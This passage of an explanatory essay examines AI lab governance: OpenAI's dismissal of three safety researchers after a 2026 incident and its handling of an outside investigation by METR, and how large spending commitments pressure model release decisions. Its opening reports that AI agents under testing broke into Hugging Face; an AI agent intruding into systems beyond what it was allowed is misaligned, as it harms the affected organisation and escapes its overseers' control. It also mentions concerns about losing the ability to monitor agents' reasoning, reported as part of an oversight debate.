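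When only a few companies build the most capable AI, most of the people who understand its dangers work for them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident and brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

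The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, said managers told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. According to Scripps News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote to the company's oversight bodies that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak openly.

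OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. Its research leaders said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed with the letter that advanced models need to stay open to monitoring. Financial Express carries the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

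OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but also that the loss would be serious even if the company had good grounds for the firings. Companies need to protect their secrets, but outside investigators need access to some of them. When the company alone decides what investigators can see, the public has to take its word. Public employees or auditors with a legal right of access would be less exposed to this problem than staff the company can fire.

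### Bills that fall due anyway

Large spending commitments could put a different kind of pressure on safety decisions. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $26 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, and it owes most of that whether or not it releases a new model. If customers are waiting for a model, such a company loses a lot of revenue by testing it for an extra three months, and investors who have just bought its shares will notice. High fixed costs also make it harder for small, cautious developers to survive, which leaves safety decisions to fewer people.

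The commitments do not force a company to race on research, however, because chips that train the next model can also serve customers who use the current one. A company that slowed its research could still earn money from its contracts. In Gan's model, a common rule causes this shift of computing power from research to customers. The pressure is therefore strongest on decisions about whether to release a finished model, and it will grow if sales fall short of the forecasts behind the contracts. No public evidence yet shows a developer releasing a model it considered unsafe in order to meet its commitments, though a company would have good reason to keep such evidence private.
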